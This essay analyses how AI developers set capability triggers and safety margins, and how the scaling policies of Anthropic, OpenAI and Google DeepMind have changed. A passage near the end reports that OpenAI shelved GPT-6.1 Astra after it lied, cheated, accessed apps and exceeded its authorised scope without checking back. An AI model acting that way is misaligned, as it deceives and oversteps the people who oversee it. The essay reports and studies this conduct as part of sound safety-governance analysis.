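Suppose a developer tests its models every I months, its safeguards take R months, and the ability doubles every D months. In the worst case, a model passes the trigger the day after a test. Nobody notices for I months, and the safeguards are ready R months after that. The ability doubles (I + R) ÷ D times in the meantime, so:

safety margin = danger level ÷ trigger = 2^((I + R) ÷ D)

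With tests every three months and nine months of work to prepare safeguards, the danger level must be 3.3 times the trigger level if time horizons double every seven months, as METR estimated in March 2025. That margin rises to about 10 times with the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November 2026. If the danger level is a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, the trigger belongs at 49 hours in the first case and 16 hours in the second. Any time people spend arguing about a test result adds to the 12 months of testing and work, so the trigger must be set lower still.

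The margin grows very quickly with the response time. These figures assume tests every three months:

| Safety work | Response time | Margin if D is 7 months | Margin if D is 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review | 2 months | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Nine-month safeguard | 9 months | 3.3 | 10 |
| Protections on the scale of ASL-3 | 20 months | 9.8 | 84 |
| Highest level of security for model weights | 5 years | 512 | about 185,000 |

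The last figure would put the trigger for a 160-hour danger level at tasks that take a person three seconds. Models passed that point years ago, so a developer that wants this level of security gains nothing by waiting for a trigger.

The formula works only for an ability with a known doubling time, and nobody knows the doubling time for helping a novice make a biological weapon. A developer can instead state the margin in months, by choosing a precursor task that it expects models to master at least I + R months before they reach the danger level.

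Another option is to define the margin by risk. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a 2024 think-tank report, tentatively suggests setting the threshold for ASL-3 two orders of magnitude below the one for ASL-4, the next level up, measured by the risk a model would pose without safeguards. If risk rose in proportion to ability, a hundredfold increase would take 24 months at the current pace, just enough for quarterly tests and a 20-month response. But that assumption is doubtful, because when an attack requires a hundred correct steps, the risk can go from almost nothing to serious within two or three doublings of ability.

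### When the pace changes or the test is wrong

A developer that chose a margin of 3.3 in early 2025 would have expected it to last twelve months. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, it lasts only 6.2 months, so in the worst case the safeguards are almost six months late. They are nearly three months late even if the developer detects that the model has passed the trigger on the day it happens. If the doubling time halves, the developer has to square the margin to get the same amount of time.

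The required margin grows if progress keeps accelerating. If the first doubling after the trigger takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, the margin must be 14 instead of 10. At 80%, it must be 30. At 70% or less, all future doublings together fit into twelve months, so no margin is large enough, and the developer would have to finish the safeguards beforehand or be able to stop.

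The pace could also slow. A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that growth of about ten times a year would probably ease in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by reward) took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. It had not eased by November. If growth does slow, triggers set for the faster pace will go off early, which costs money but does not reduce safety.

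The margin must also cover errors in the tests. If a measurement may be wrong by a factor of E, the developer has to multiply the margin by E. The plausible error factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler gives for METR's time horizons would raise a margin of 10 to 23. Reducing that factor to 1.2 would help as much as finishing the safeguards 3.4 months sooner.

When the error is as large as the margin, a reading exactly at the trigger may come from a model already at the danger level. For example, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval that reached 66 hours, or 5.5 times the estimate. A developer with a trigger at 12 hours and a danger level 3.3 times higher could not have ruled out that the model was past the danger level.

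The opposite error causes false alarms. With a tenfold margin and a tenfold error, the trigger could go off for a model at a hundredth of the danger level, two years early. After a few false alarms, the developer would be tempted to raise the trigger.

### A pause instead of a large margin

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. Effective compute is roughly the computing power needed to train an equally capable model without improvements in training methods. Anthropic designed the tests to trigger before a model reached the danger threshold, leaving a sixfold buffer in effective compute.

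The buffer was larger than the interval so that a model could not jump over it between two tests. It was not meant to last until the safeguards were ready. For that, Anthropic promised to "pause training before a model's capability level outstrips the Containment Measures" it had in place. During a pause the developer's models stop improving, so R drops out of the formula:

safety margin with a pause = 2^(I ÷ D)

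With tests every three months, that is 1.8 at the current pace instead of 10. This policy relied mainly on the promise to pause, without which the buffer would have been much too small for a safeguard that takes a long time to put in place.

Anthropic said that if a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, staff would stop training and check whether it was a false alarm. If the model had already passed the next danger threshold, they would lock down its weights and consider deleting them. The company said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It reserved the right to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent catastrophe.

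Another advantage of tying tests to fourfold increases in effective compute, rather than to the calendar, is that the tests become more frequent as progress speeds up. At the growth rates Genewein and colleagues give, such an increase takes about seven months at the old pace of progress and 3.4 months at double that pace.

### What Anthropic dropped and added

According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, the company lengthened the testing interval from three months to six in October 2024 because quarterly deadlines had pushed its teams to test often rather than well. The change is reasonable if the better tests have smaller errors, but the longer interval alone raises the margin for a nine-month safeguard from 10 to 18 at today's pace.

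Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in the same revision, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine its size. That is true, but uncertainty about the right margin is normally a reason to choose a larger one. Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further progress would change the results, and a requirement to show that a model was far enough from each threshold. If it could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

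Anthropic made two smaller changes in 2025. In March it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it reached the level below. On 14 May it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it activated ASL-3 for the first time. Anthropic argued that the relevant danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from a few employees stealing a model. That may well be right, but the timing makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic had come to understand the threat better or had weakened the requirement so that it could meet it.

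The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It now promises to delay a highly capable model, meaning one that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research, in only two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It would then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
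- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It would then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic says that it would still strongly consider a pause in other cases.

Some requirements became stricter. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It must get an outside review when the report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, and at least 200 employees must receive the unredacted text. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can demand further reviews.

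These steps make it easier to see what Anthropic is doing, but they are slow. A model that passed a trigger just after one report's cut-off date might not be covered until the next report, six months later. If the outside review then took as long as METR's latest, which was published 113 days after the cut-off, outsiders would not see a reviewed assessment until nearly ten months after the model passed the trigger. At the current pace, the ability would have grown more than sixfold by then. The delay could be shorter, because Anthropic must publish a separate analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

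### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches "High" capability in a tracked area must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it is released. A model that reaches "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI removed the low and medium levels of its 2023 version and stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous ability. It also now tests each major new system instead of testing at every doubling of effective compute.

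A gate on release needs little margin if the company actually waits until safeguards are in place. The gate protects against misuse by customers, but below the "Critical" level it does little about a model that is dangerous inside the company. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Google DeepMind has come closest to writing the formula into its rules. Its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 introduced early warning tests that flag when a critical capability level "may be reached before the evaluations are run again". The company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. In 2025 it dropped those numbers and promised to test regularly, saying it might test more often or lower the alert level if progress made its buffer inadequate. Those are the right adjustments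 when D shrinks, but outsiders can no longer check whether the company has made them.

| Policy | Interval between tests | Numerical buffer | What happens if safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times effective compute, and 3 months | 6 times | pause |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 times effective compute, or 6 months | none | interim measures |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | none | delay only under conditions about competitors |
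| OpenAI, April 2025 | each major new system | none | no release at "High", no further development at "Critical" |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times effective compute, and 3 months | enough to last until the next test | a response plan |

### The dispute over doubled progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to read a trigger even when a company has written it down. Under version 3.4 of its policy, models can meet the threshold by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They can also meet it through a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has three parts:

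1. Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress that it would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much.
2. The automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause.
3. If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026. Anthropic (2026) described the April change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy's substance. The July revision made the threshold harder to meet by excluding the case in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace constant. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

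According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of its August report was just below two, and the company considered a higher true figure plausible. METR's figure of 1.97, from one of Anthropic's indicators, is only 1.5% below the threshold of two, but METR considered anything from about 1.3 to 3 unsurprising. With that much uncertainty, the exact position of the threshold hardly matters.

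Assessments of whether Anthropic had met the threshold changed several times within about ten days in November. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus for selling shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed it. The next day Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. In a document dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November it amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

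Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The policy's phrase "observe or expect" allows for both. Of the definition's three parts, the third has the weakest public evidence, since there is much better evidence that the pace has increased than that it will keep increasing. Anthropic still had good reason to declare the threshold met, because the doubling time would have shrunk again by the time continued acceleration was certain.

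A doubled pace of progress is a late trigger for safeguards, because the margin a developer needs has already been squared by the time anyone can measure the doubling. METR warned of this in a May review of Anthropic's previous Risk Report, objecting that the report's argument overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

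The declaration makes outside review compulsory for heavily redacted Risk Reports and makes the two conditions about competitors apply, but it does not require Anthropic to stop. Three weeks later, on 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as its current policy.

### The "no fire alarm" argument

Yudkowsky predicted this kind of argument in 2017, when he wrote that people would be able to dispute every sign short of general AI itself. He also doubted that experts could say in advance what the signs would be. He recalls that when he asked a conference panel to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years, nobody answered at first.

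Advance commitments are the best reply to him, because people then only have to agree that a reading has passed a certain line. The people who proposed such commitments in 2023 did not expect to get the lines right immediately. One of them, who developed the idea with METR, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policies should be "works in progress rather than sacred cows". But the pressure on a company revising its policy is greatest when it is about to reach a trigger.

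Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects a developer to change a threshold or find another way to ignore it if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects the developer to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed the threshold even if it is technically below it. Companies would then be following their judgement at the time, and the written trigger would matter mainly as a reason to examine the model.

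Companies' record on safety commitments is better than you would expect from Yudkowsky's argument, but it does not refute the argument. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in 2025 without proof that they were needed. Without a written threshold, it would probably not have told investors in November 2026 that AI was dramatically accelerating its research. But the 2025 safeguards were nearly finished when they were triggered, and using them did not stop a release. So far, commitments have been better at getting companies to admit they have crossed a threshold than at getting them to make large sacrifices.

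OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest counterexample. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, and *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company planned to release the new version in October. GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, but OpenAI confirmed the cancellation on 28 September.

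The OpenAI model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported its actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it went beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). A rival could have called these results a modest step backwards in an otherwise better product. OpenAI shelved the model anyway, so disputable evidence can be enough when one company has the authority to decide.

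### How many months the delays gained

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. Customers therefore waited roughly a month longer than planned for a model beyond GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview gave defenders about two months before a model of the same class went on general sale.

The US government also began to intervene before releases. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government gets access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the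 Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

| Step | Time gained | Growth in ability over that time, if D is 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | about 1 month | 1.2 times |
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview | 2 months | 1.5 times |
| Commerce Department forces a withdrawal | 19 days | 1.1 times |
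| Government access before release | up to 30 days | 1.2 times |
| Needed for a nine-month safeguard | 9 months | 5.7 times |

Thirty days is enough to measure a model's time horizon, which takes METR at least one to two weeks, and to fix a few specific faults. It is too short for an outside review like METR's latest ones, let alone for building a new safeguard. Early access also adds no time for safety work if officials only examine the model. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information, so outsiders cannot tell whether early access has changed any safeguards.

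All four steps delay only public use, so they gain little time against a model that might escape human control. The company can still use the model internally and train the next one.

### What competition takes away

When one developer stops, the world gains only the time until another developer without the same safeguards reaches the same level:

time gained = the shorter of the delay and the lead over the next such developer

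If Anthropic paused for nine months while it was one month ahead, the pause would delay the danger by one month, and the danger would come from a different company. CA23 predicts a shorter lead. A pause would still have some value because one fewer company would be taking the risk, but it could not replace a large safety margin.

Anthropic uses this reasoning to justify its 2026 rewrite, arguing that if careful companies stop alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, says it thinks that being honest about this is better, on balance, than leaving in place promises that a company will not follow. It also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

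Conditional promises are also weak because a company may not know whether the condition has been met. Anthropic has promised to match its competitors' caution if it has strong evidence that all of them are being cautious, but it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. If every company adopts the same rule, each can wait for evidence about the others while none slows down.

The incentives support the same conclusion. Brinsa notes that in September 2026 Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's October prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down on its own, apart from hosting outside evaluators. On his reading, its business plan centers on AI that improves AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

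Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether that case is good enough. A regulator with that power could stop all the leading companies in its country at once, so their leads over one another would no longer matter. The pause would then help only until developers in other countries, or those who publish their models' weights, caught up. If open-weight models trail by 3 to 12 months, as Bengio and colleagues estimate, a joint pause would gain that much time, and a safeguard that takes nine months to prepare would be ready only if the gap were nine months or more.
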